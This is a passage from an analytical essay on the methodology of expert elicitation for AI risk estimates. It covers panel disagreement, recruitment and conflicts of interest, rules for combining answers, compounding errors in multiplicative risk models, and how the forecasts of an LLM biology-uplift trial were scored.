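A small episode in AI research resembles the Livermore dispute. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of an AI model. The experts gave an estimate for each of five tasks in turn from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, and were told each time that the task was the hardest the model could solve. The researchers gave them a baseline probability of 25% for criminals without AI.

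The researchers split the experts into two groups to keep discussions manageable. They put people from the same organisation in different groups and included members from the public and private sectors in each. Both groups had the same materials and followed the IDEA protocol, with five minutes of discussion for each task.

| Hardest task the model can solve (fastest human team's time) | Group A's mean | Group B's mean | Gap in points |
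|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% (4 people) | 27% (3 people) | 1 |
| 42 minutes | 42% (4) | 28% (3) | 14 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% (3) | 30% (2) | 9 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% (3) | 33% (2) | 25 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% (3) | 38% (2) | 34 |

Lorenz and Fritz calculate an average gap of 16.6 percentage points. On the last task, Group A thought the model would add 47 points to the criminals' chance of success, and Group B thought it would add 13. A regulator who heard only from Group A would get an uplift estimate more than three times as high as one who heard only from Group B.

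The groups had settled on different arguments. Members of Group A reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B thought that self-contained puzzles reveal little about real malware, which involves many connected problems. Discussion seems to have strengthened these positions. On the fourth task, one member of Group A raised their estimate from 40% to 55% after the other two had said 55% and 60%. On the last task, a member of Group B wrote that the discussion had given them reason to think less about how hard the puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network.

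In the variance model, such a shared influence belongs to the panel term. But the groups may also have differed from the start. The first task was so easy that they had little to disagree about, so the similar medians of their private answers before they had discussed any task (29% and 25.5%) don't rule this out. Private answers to all five tasks before any discussion would have shown how much the conversations contributed to the difference between the groups.

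The groups were also tiny, with three people in one and two in the other. With the standard deviations assumed earlier, the odds from panels of these sizes would typically differ about 4.4-fold, and on the last task these two groups' odds differed 4.1-fold. The result shows that very small panels are unreliable, but not how much two panels of twenty would differ.

Combining the groups conceals the split. The five final answers to the last task average 58%, although nobody answered between 38% and 70%. The paper's summary gives a 40–65% chance of success for criminals whose model has mastered the whole benchmark, a range that contains none of those five answers.

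### Duplicate panels in medicine

The most thorough test of whether different panels agree comes from medicine. In the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, a panel of doctors rates, on a scale from 1 to 9, how well a procedure suits each of many types of patient. *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures* (Paul Shekelle, James Kahan and colleagues, 1998) tested the method with three parallel panels on operations to restore blood flow to the heart and another three on hysterectomy. The researchers drew each nine-member panel at random from experts nominated by specialist societies, balancing the panels by specialty.

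Any two heart panels agreed in 94% to 96% of cases on whether the operation was inappropriate, and any two hysterectomy panels agreed in 70% to 88%. Two panels that call nearly everything acceptable will agree most of the time by chance, so the researchers also calculated kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when panels agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was only about 0.5 for both procedures. When the researchers applied the panels' criteria to real patients, the share of operations judged inappropriate varied twofold depending on which panel's criteria they used.

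AI risk panels could show the same pattern. Two panels might agree that 20 of 24 risks are small but differ widely on the four that matter for a decision. Reporting the average agreement across all questions would make the panels look more consistent than they are.

The ratings in this study are not probabilities of rare events, and doctors can draw on clinical trials and thousands of past patients, so panels on AI risk will probably agree less. The design would still work for them, because it relies on outside nomination, a random draw and panels that run at the same time.

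Running the panels at the same time is important. Experts assessed the volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain, the proposed site for American nuclear waste, in 1996, and the project updated the assessment in 2008. The update isn't a clean replication, because it came after twelve more years of research. Two panels on AI risk held a year apart would have the same problem.

### How many people, and who picks them

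Advice on running a discussion favours small panels, while advice on sampling favours larger ones. The NRC suggests having four to six experts make the judgements, and reports that workshops become less effective beyond six or seven. Each expert has to present her reasoning and question everyone else's, and in a larger group she can't properly take in all the arguments. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues kept their groups small for a similar reason.

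Five people are too small a sample. Suppose 70% of a field thinks a risk is small, 30% thinks it is large, and nobody is in between. If an organiser draws two panels of five at random and reports each panel's median, each median will be the view of that panel's majority.

| Members per panel | Chance that the two medians come from opposite camps |
|---|---|
| 5 | 27% |
| 9 | 18% |
| 15 | 10% |
| 25 | 3% |

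If experts in the field are split evenly between two camps, two panels drawn at random have a 50% chance of producing medians in different camps, however large the panels are. A larger panel makes the median more stable only when one camp has a clear majority, so a report should always give the full spread of answers.

Organisers can meet both needs by recruiting about 25 people and dividing them at random into discussion groups of five or six. Differences between the groups show how much the discussions affect the result. They don't show the effect of recruitment, because the same team invited everyone.

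To limit that effect, organisers should look beyond people they know. They can ask several bodies with different outlooks for nominations, sort the names by field and type of employer, and draw at random within each category. If someone declines, the next name should come from the same category. The report should list the nominating bodies, because a critic may notice that they all have the same funder.

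### Refusals, dropouts and exclusions

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues give a full account of how their panel shrank. They invited 20 experts, and 11 accepted. Two of those could not attend and two left halfway through, so seven finished. The researchers then excluded two of the seven because conversations after the workshop confirmed that they had misunderstood the question, leaving five complete sets of answers.

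Experts who decline to join a panel may differ from those who accept. Someone who finds AI catastrophes far-fetched has little reason to spend an afternoon estimating their probability, and an AI company may forbid its staff to take part. If nine of 20 invited experts answer and all nine put a risk below 1%, a majority of the 20 could still put it at 1% or higher. Organisers can partly check for this by asking everyone who declines for a reason and a rough estimate, which takes a minute.

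Dropouts are easier to examine because they answered some questions before leaving. The two who left the cybersecurity workshop early had answered the first two tasks. Removing their answers changes neither group's mean on the second task by more than 0.2 points, so their departure probably didn't create the gap.

Excluding people afterwards is riskier, since organisers often suspect a misunderstanding because an answer surprised them. The paper's table of individual answers lists seven people, two of whom stop after the second task, so it apparently omits the two excluded experts. Readers therefore can't see what difference the exclusions made. It is better to agree the grounds for exclusion in advance, have someone who hasn't seen the numbers apply them, and publish the excluded answers separately. Budnitz and colleagues similarly recommend that, before work begins, organisers discuss with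 the panel formal criteria for removing a member.

### Conflicts of interest

The NRC asks experts to disclose potential conflicts before the organisers select them, and to speak for themselves rather than their employers. People who work for, or receive substantial support from, companies that hold or want a nuclear licence should not take part unless they have knowledge nobody else in the field has.

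For AI, that exception could easily apply in most cases. A developer's employees often have unique knowledge, because they have used the unreleased model and know how its safeguards fail. They may also own shares whose value depends on its release. The NRC separates experts who make estimates from "resource experts", who present data and answer questions but make no judgements. An AI panel could use the same division to avoid this conflict, with the developer's engineers briefing the panel, answering hostile questions, and leaving before the panel makes its estimates.

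Financial interests can also raise risk estimates. A researcher whose institute depends on donors who worry about AI has some reason to find the risk large, and a company that sells safety testing gains from public concern. Organisers who exclude only developers' staff may therefore replace one bias with another.

The NRC's guidance also quotes an older staff recommendation that treats "professional viewpoints viewed as unalterable by conflicting data or reason" as a potential conflict. Several well-known participants on both sides of the AI debate might hold such viewpoints. A practical check is to ask each candidate what findings would make her double or halve her estimate. A candidate who can't name either kind of finding is better suited to presenting a position to the panel than to sitting on it.

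Naming the panellists lets readers look for conflicts of interest that the organisers missed or thought harmless. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues list nine participants with their employers, and one of the nine is also an author of the paper. This may well have made no difference to the results, but readers couldn't take it into account without the list.

The financial interests of a study's funder also matter. The utilities that funded EPRI stood to save money if the hazard was low, and EPRI's estimates were lower than those of Livermore, the laboratory funded by the regulator. A developer that commissions its own panel is in the same position as the utilities. Livermore's estimates later fell towards EPRI's, which shows that the party with the financial interest isn't always further off, but nobody could have known that from EPRI's study alone.

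### Reporting groups within a panel

When a panel mixes professions, the report should give each group's median, spread and number of members. The organisers should choose the groups before they see any answers, because if 20 people are divided in enough ways (by field, employer, country or seniority), some division will show a striking gap by chance. Under the earlier assumptions, two groups of five from the same panel typically differ 2.5-fold even if profession has no effect.

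Small groups also make individuals identifiable. If a panel has two employees of AI companies and the report gives their average, each of them can work out what the other said. Organisers can merge such groups or get the members' consent, but they should not drop the breakdown. A regulator would want to know if a developer's employees all answered 0.1% and everyone else answered 3%.

### Would a second panel use up the experts?

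Very few people understand both virology and advanced AI, and many of them already answer several surveys a year. A second panel may therefore seem wasteful. It could leave both panels short of the best people, and its members will probably know members of the first.

Splitting a small pool of experts into two panels need not reduce precision. Suppose 40 people are qualified. With the standard deviations used earlier, and leaving aside the effect of the protocol, the average of a single panel of 40 would typically be off by a factor of 1.7. The combined average of two separate panels of 20 would be off by a factor of 1.5, because whatever influences one panel has no effect on the other. The regulator can also see how far apart the two panels are. The calculation assumes that the panels are independent. If one organiser recruits both from the same network, their shared background doesn't average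 out, and they will agree more closely than independent panels would.

Two panels can also agree by chance. If panels of 20 typically differ 2.2-fold, about 18% of pairs will come within a factor of 1.2 of each other. A close match between two panels is therefore encouraging but doesn't prove that a third would agree. A tenfold gap is a clear warning that the estimate depends on who is on the panel.

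For some questions, there are too few experts to form a second panel. The NRC advises that elicitation may be unsuitable when there aren't enough experts to represent the technical community. If only eight people in the world can judge a laboratory step, the organisers should ask all eight, so that the panel covers the whole field, and publish what each one said.

In most other cases, the second panel can be much cheaper than the first, because it only needs to answer the three or four questions that affect the result most, rather than all forty. Not every estimate needs a second panel. If a panel puts a risk at 0.01% and the regulator's limit is 1%, another panel would have to give an estimate a hundred times higher to change the decision. If the first estimate is 0.8%, an ordinary difference between panels could put the risk over the limit, so the developer should pay for a second panel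 before the regulator approves the model.

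## Combining the answers into one result

Even when nobody disputes the panel or the question, the aggregation rule can decide whether a model passes. Suppose five experts put the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%, and a regulator forbids anything above 1%. The model fails if the analyst uses the mean (1.38%), but passes if she uses the median (0.5%) or the geometric mean of the odds (about 0.6%). To get the last figure, she averages the experts' log-odds and converts the result back into a probability.

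### What each rule assumes

The rules react very differently when one expert gives a more extreme answer.

| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer rises to 10% | Lowest answer falls to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.38% | 2.38% | 1.36% |
| Median | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.60% | 0.70% | 0.24% |

The mean suits a regulator who thinks that one of the five experts is right but has no idea which. Each expert then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the overall risk is the average of the five probabilities. Nearly three quarters of the 1.38% comes from the fifth expert's estimate, so the mean is almost the same whether the first expert says 0.1% or 0.001%.

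The geometric mean of odds fits a different situation, in which all five experts are estimating the same quantity and each is off by some factor, as likely too high as too low. Averaging the log-odds lets those errors cancel. But one very low answer can pull the result down far, and an answer of zero makes it zero whatever the other answers are. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, warn of the same problem when analysts combine whole probability curves this way, because any value that one expert rules out gets zero probability in the group's curve.

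Using the median means taking the middle expert's answer as representative, however far away the others are. The median would stay at 0.5% even if the two most worried experts both said 50%. This is sensible if extreme answers are mostly mistakes, but dangerous if those two experts know something the others don't.

The rules can also give different totals when analysts split a risk by cause. Suppose one expert puts the risk of an epidemic at 1% from terrorists and 0.01% from governments, and a colleague gives the same figures the other way round. Both think the total is 1.01%. The geometric mean is about 0.1% for each cause, so adding the two gives about 0.2%. The arithmetic mean is 0.505% for each cause, which adds up to the 1.01% both experts gave.

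The mean is the best choice for a regulator who cares about expected deaths, because it accounts for the chance that the most worried expert is right. But the decision then depends on whether that expert thought carefully about her 5% estimate, so her reasons need the closest reading.

Each rule can be defended, so an analyst who has already seen the answers can pick the result she wants and then justify the rule that gives it. Here, a developer would be tempted to choose the median, and a campaigner the mean. Williams and colleagues note that specifying the rule before the elicitation removes the suspicion that it was chosen for its result. Ideally, the regulator specifies the rule along with the limit, because "no more than 1%" is much stricter for a mean than for a median when a few answers are high. The analyst can still publish the results under the other rules to show readers how much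 the choice matters.

### Weighting experts by past performance

An average can give experts different weights. In Cooke's classical method, an expert's weight is her calibration score on the seed questions (how well her stated ranges match the true answers) multiplied by a score for giving narrow ranges. Anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff gets no weight. In the five-expert example, with the other four weighted equally, the mean would fall to 0.48% if the expert who said 5% missed the cutoff, and rise to 2.7% if she received half the total weight.

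Williams and colleagues compared the classical method with equal weights and with the Sheffield framework. Their three experts were helping to plan a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. In 2019 the experts answered ten seed questions individually, then discussed the same questions and agreed on joint answers. To test the classical method fairly, the researchers combined the individual answers to each question using weights calculated from the other nine.

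| | Squared error of central estimate (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical method | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| Sheffield framework | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

The last two scores depend on the whole curve and are better when it puts a high probability near the true answer. Every way of combining the answers beat the best single expert on both scores. The classical method gave the most accurate central estimates, and the Sheffield framework gave the best curves. Three experts and ten questions are too few to show which is better in general. The Sheffield answers also had an advantage, because the experts were considering the questions for the second time and had a facilitator to clear up misunderstandings.

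When the researchers calculated weights from all ten questions, one expert received a weight of zero. This expert had differed most from the others on four questions that asked for a number of people per 100,000 instead of a percentage. Without those four questions, the same expert would have had the largest weight of the three (0.45, against 0.26 and 0.29). The three experts' views on those questions came closer together during the discussion. If the unfamiliar scale was the problem, discussion corrected it, whereas weighting discarded the expert's answers to all the other questions, including the probabilities that the trial needed.

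More seed questions would make the weights more stable, but experts have limited time. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration.

Cooke's group at Delft University of Technology built an archive of studies with seed questions, which lets other researchers test different rules on old answers. Reanalyses of such studies have produced mixed results, according to a summary by Williams and colleagues. Robert Clemen found in 2008 that performance weights gave more informative but less well calibrated results than equal weights. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found in 2009 that the two did about equally well. In 2014 a team that included Cooke examined 48 datasets and found that performance weights were usually better calibrated, but the error under equal weights was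 only 3% higher. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers run the test, since performance weights look better on the seed questions used to set them than on new ones.

A 3% gain is small compared with the nearly threefold gap between the mean and the median in the five-expert example. Performance weights may still be worth using where good seed questions exist, but assessors who use them still have to choose between a mean and a median.

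No rule for combining estimates can remove errors that the experts share. Kevin Wilson found correlations of 0.67 or more between experts in 93% of the elicitation studies he tested, according to Williams and colleagues. If the errors of every pair of experts on a panel of nine had a correlation of 0.67, averaging their estimates would reduce the error only about as much as averaging the estimates of 1.4 independent experts.

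### From nine experts to a yearly loss

AI risk models usually require combining answers across the steps of an attack as well as across people. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did both in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Human experts estimated AI's effect on one of them, while language models stood in for experts on the other eight. In the scenario the human experts assessed, a gang of about ten professionals attacks a small or medium-sized company with ransomware and steals its data.

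The researchers started from the four factors described earlier and took the attack steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The steps include getting into the network, gaining wider access rights and moving between machines. For each factor, the researchers used data from police, government agencies and security companies to set a baseline without AI, and had a cybersecurity expert review that baseline.

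To measure what an AI system can do, they chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench tests models on real software flaws for which companies have paid rewards. For each task, the experts estimated the value a factor would have if the gang had an AI that could solve that task and all the easier ones.

Each expert had 50 estimates to make, one for each of five tasks under ten factors. For each estimate, they gave the usual IDEA best guess and range, plus their confidence that the truth lay within the range. To limit the work, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part in the two rounds, with an online workshop in between.

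Finally, the researchers fitted a probability curve to each set of numbers and ran a simulation. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss in dollars. Many runs give a range of possible losses.

Drawing every factor from the same expert avoids an error that can arise from averaging the experts' answers for each step. Suppose one expert gives two steps chances of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 90%. Both put the chance of completing the two steps at 9%. Averaging their answers for each step would instead give 50% × 50% = 25%, which neither expert believes.

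The nine experts' estimates varied far more for quantities (actors, attempts and losses) than for probabilities. Some experts expected AI to bring in new gangs, but others replied that the main barrier to entry isn't technical, since the ransomware group LockBit asked its partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Some thought automation would save gangs a lot of time and so lead to more attacks, while others doubted that gangs would want the added attention.

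Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, but disagreement about probabilities did not. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attacks has no such limit.

The simulated losses were very uneven. In the human experts' version with AI, the mean loss was higher than the loss in at least three quarters of the runs. A summary that gave only the median would have looked much less alarming. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

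### How errors multiply

Suppose a model multiplies ten estimates, each typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, some estimates are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, each error is about 0.18, and the ten combine to 0.18 × √10, or about 0.56, so the product is typically off by a factor of about 3.6. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, they cancel much less.

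| Correlation between the errors | Typical error in the result |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold |
| 1 (all in the same direction) | 58-fold |

An expert's errors are likely to be correlated across factors. An expert who overestimates how much skill at benchmark puzzles helps with real attacks will probably overestimate it at every step. The simulation captures differences between experts, but it draws each of an expert's factors separately, as if the errors were independent. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the simulated range.

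Murray and colleagues describe a related difficulty with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. If such an argument needs ten independent claims to be true, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.5% confidence in each claim. They believe that eliciting ranges and simulating the total still allows confident statements about risk, but this is too optimistic if the errors are strongly correlated.

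Errors also differ in size between factors. In an invented example, a chain contains three quantities that are each typically off by a factor of 3 and seven probabilities that are each typically off by a factor of 1.2. If the errors are independent, the result is typically off by a factor of 7.1. Removing every error from the seven probabilities would reduce that only to 6.7. If AI risk models resemble this chain, a team with money for one more study should spend it on counting attackers or measuring losses rather than on refining the probability of a single step.

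### Asking about the parts or the whole

If errors multiply like this, it may be better not to split the question. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has argued that cybersecurity experts would estimate yearly damage more accurately if someone described the AI system to them and asked them directly for a figure. An expert who answers that question can allow for effects that multiplying separate estimates leaves out. For example, attacks may become more frequent if they are very profitable, companies may improve their defences once losses mount, and criminals may run out of easy targets.

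Roger also objects to the idea that agreement on narrow questions favours splitting. If all nine experts agree on every step but would give totals that differ tenfold, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and a model that the organisers designed hides that disagreement.

Jakub Kryś, one of the researchers behind the ransomware model, replied that experts in the workshops had found narrower questions easier to reason about. He pointed to studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which splitting a question improved the estimates, though he conceded that they may not apply to this kind of model. He also expected experts who answer one broad question to imagine different scenarios without noticing. And only a model split into parts can show where the risk comes from, which a company needs to know before deciding what to defend. Kryś was unsure whether the gain from easier questions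 remains after the answers are multiplied together.

Roger has the stronger argument about accuracy where the missing factors are large, as they seem to be in cybercrime. Kryś is right about auditing, because if a panel says only "$2 billion a year", a reviewer can't tell whether it expects more attacks or costlier ones. The practical answer is to ask experts to estimate both the steps and the total, then publish the difference. If an expert's steps multiply to $200 million and she estimates the total at $2 billion, she should explain what the model leaves out.

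Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, collected both kinds of answer. His model for GovAI, a research organisation, multiplies six numbers, from how many people have a relevant background to how many would die if an attack started an epidemic. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. They gave their own range for each number, saw the results calculated from their ranges, and then gave a separate "all things considered" estimate of each outcome. Several gave estimates that differed from the model's result, but overall it was close to what they believed.

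This is only mild support for the model, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and estimates and saw the product of their own numbers just before giving their overall estimates. The instructions also called for quick estimates of the outcome before the reviewers went through the evidence for each number. Comparing these with the final answers would show how much using the model changed the reviewers' estimates.

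The reviewers' uncertainty grew along the chain. Their typical 90% range spanned about a factor of 10 for the number of people capable of an attack, 100 for the yearly chance of an epidemic, and 1,000 for expected deaths. One reviewer thought the process would compound errors and added, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

Righetti also warned the reviewers that people who multiply a long chain of probabilities tend to get too low a result. They forget that anyone who passes the first step is probably more skilled than average, and so more likely to pass the next. If three steps each have a 50% chance on their own, multiplying them gives 12.5%. But if passing the first step raises the chance of passing each of the other two to 80%, the right answer is 32%.

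Righetti's results also show that the choice between a mean and a median comes up again when summarizing a simulation. He gives the baseline risk, without advanced AI, as 2,000 expected deaths a year, which is the median of his simulated results. Their 90% range is 146 to 35,000. If the results follow a lognormal curve, the usual shape for a product of many uncertain factors, their mean is about four times the median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year. A government comparing the cost of a safeguard with the average number of lives it would save needs the mean.

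### What a reader needs for recomputation

To recompute the result of a simulated risk model, a reader needs:

- every expert's answers from every round, including the ranges
- the aggregation rule, and what the analyst did with zeros and missing answers
- the method for turning each range into a probability curve
- the code, with the versions of any software it relies on
- the number of simulation runs and the random seed
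- every answer that the analyst excluded or corrected, and why

The random seed is the number that starts a computer's sequence of random draws. With the same seed, code and software, a reader should get exactly the published figure. Without the seed, the reader has to judge whether a small difference is due to chance. For results as uneven as Righetti's, the mean of 1,000 runs is typically off by about 12% and the mean of 100,000 runs by about 1%. Chance could therefore easily explain a 5% mismatch with 1,000 runs, but the same mismatch with 100,000 runs would point to a real discrepancy.

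Exclusions and corrections can matter more than the seed. In the ransomware study, one expert gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks. An analyst could reasonably keep, query or drop such answers, but a reader needs to know which she did.

Answers that experts agree on through discussion need different records. In the motor neurone disease study, the experts discussed published data and settled on lower values for two quantities than their separate curves had suggested. Those values cannot be calculated from the individual answers, so a reader can check only how the facilitator turned the agreed judgements into a curve. The reader needs notes of the discussion to understand how the experts reached those judgements.

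Both AI models contain small discrepancies that show why these details matter. Righetti's summary gives one of the six numbers as about 33% for two groups of people, while the matching table in his main text gives about 26%. He has put an interactive version of the model online, so readers can at least try both percentages.

The discrepancy in the ransomware study concerns which of the experts' answers represent the AI of 2025. The best available result on BountyBench was five solved tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. The researchers added those ranks to get 113. Because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, they treated the AI as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. They then looked for the hardest of these 14 that the human experts had considered, and chose one they describe as 13th.

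A table in the same appendix lists that task as 16th. The full ranking includes two flaws in the same program, ranked 13th and 16th, so someone may have confused them. If the table is right, the rule should have led to a much easier task, ranked 3rd, and the estimate for the AI of 2025 should have come from the experts' answers about that task. A reader can find the problem from the published ranking, but would need the individual answers and the code to work out how much it changes the estimated loss. Murray and colleagues said they would release the experts' reasons and the code separately.

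## Consistency is not accuracy

An estimate can pass every test of reproducibility and still be wrong. Suppose a panel considers 100 unfamiliar laboratory techniques and gives each a 30% chance that a novice could master it in two months. The members give the same answers a month later, and a second panel agrees with them. When novices try the techniques, they master six of the 100 in that time, so the panels' estimates were five times too high.

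The panel was badly *calibrated*. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 30% happen about 30% of the time. But someone who says 6% for every technique is perfectly calibrated and still can't identify the six techniques that novices will master. A *scoring rule* measures both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The best known is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The panel would score 0.114, and the forecaster who always says 6% would score 0.056. A forecaster who gave 50% to ten techniques, of which novices mastered five, and 1% to the other 90, of which they mastered one, would score 0.035. The Brier score is also *proper*, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe.

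### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The best direct test of forecasts about uplift is the wet-lab trial behind the two-round survey of superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a series of hands-on biology tasks without guidance. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Before the results came out, the forecasters predicted the main measure, which was the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

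| | Internet alone | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median superforecaster (30 people) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist (17 people) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.8 |

The median biosecurity expert's answers fell between those of the other two groups, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

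Bad luck could explain the overall error for the internet group. If novices had a true success rate of 12%, five or fewer of 76 would succeed in about 9% of trials. Bad luck can't explain the error for the other group, because with a true rate of 27%, four or fewer of 77 would succeed only about once in a million trials. Even with the superforecasters' 16%, that would happen in about 0.4% of trials.

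The trial is much weaker evidence about uplift itself. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so it includes the doubling that the superforecasters expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people succeeded that the trial was too small. They calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Two more successes in the language-model group would have put it ahead, and Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, notes in its summary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants can swing the main result.

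The ranking of the forecasters is uncertain too. None of the institute's tests found a difference between the groups at the usual 5% significance level. When its researchers resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept their order in more than three quarters of the samples, so a different order is quite possible. Stronger evidence of a difference comes from the institute's scoring of everyone on 12 questions about the trial. The best 15 forecasters were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. None of the 17 virologists made the top 15, which would happen only about 1.5% of the time if accuracy were unrelated to profession. However, the 12 questions overlap, so anyone who expected novices to struggle would have done well on many of them.

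The virologists look better when scored on the ratio. Their medians imply that language models would multiply the success rate by 1.3. In a later analysis pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks (95% range 0.69 to 2.35). For a risk model that multiplies a measured baseline by an uplift factor, the virologists' ratio would have been more useful than the superforecasters' success rates. This doesn't prove that the virologists were right about uplift, since the estimate is very uncertain and the ratio of two medians can differ from the typical expert's ratio. But organisers who want to rank experts should decide which quantity to score before they see the results.

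The result also comes from models that are now more than a year old. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. In one core task, 56 of the 60 people in the language-model group who ordered materials seemed to choose correctly. According to the notebooks, only 29 of them went on to try an approach that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. Bad advice had therefore held people back at a stage that needed no manual skill. The researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect that future trials could show more uplift.

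*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models substantially helped novices who worked on computer-based biology problems for up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

After learning the trial's result, the forecasters predicted what a repeat with newer models would find. Their median forecast for the language-model group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, only a result of five people falls in that range. These forecasts may be too low, although the ones they made in 2025 were too high.

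### The opposite error about AI progress

In the persuasion tournament of 2022, forecasters had to predict the models' abilities instead of the models' usefulness to novices. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the actual outcomes on four tests of AI.

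| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes aren't independent, because faster progress in AI makes each of them more likely, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen.

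Both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was ($4.50 and $3.50 per kilogram, against an actual $7.50). They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

No single correction would have fixed these forecasts. Doubling every probability, for example, would have improved the mathematics olympiad forecasts but worsened the trial forecasts. The two errors also affect different steps of a risk model: the estimate of how soon an AI model reaches a given score, and the estimate of how much a novice gains from using it. They might partly cancel when an analyst multiplies the estimates, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

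The more accurate group also varied by topic, with domain experts closer on AI progress and superforecasters closer on the trial. Over all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends. Taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the gap between groups.

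### Seed questions and Cooke's score

Cooke's seed questions, drawn from the experts' own field, build a test of accuracy into the elicitation. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports an example from an elicitation on food-borne illness at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200, and the average best guess of the 48 experts was 533.

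For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value with a 5% chance that the truth is below it, a middle value with a 50% chance, and a high value with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the bins about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out how the score measures the mismatch:

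*T* = 2 × *N* × the sum over the four bins of *s* × ln(*s* ÷ *p*)

*N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of true answers that fell into a bin, and *p* is the share expected to. An empty bin adds zero to *T*. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds *T*, which is roughly how often a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

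Here are two invented experts who each answered ten seed questions.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected share | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| Between low and middle | 45% | 4 | 2 |
| Between middle and high | 45% | 4 | 4 |
| Above the high value | 5% | 1 | 4 |
| *T* | | 0.89 | 12.4 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.006 |

Expert B's ranges were too low and too narrow, and with a cutoff of 0.05 this expert would get no weight.

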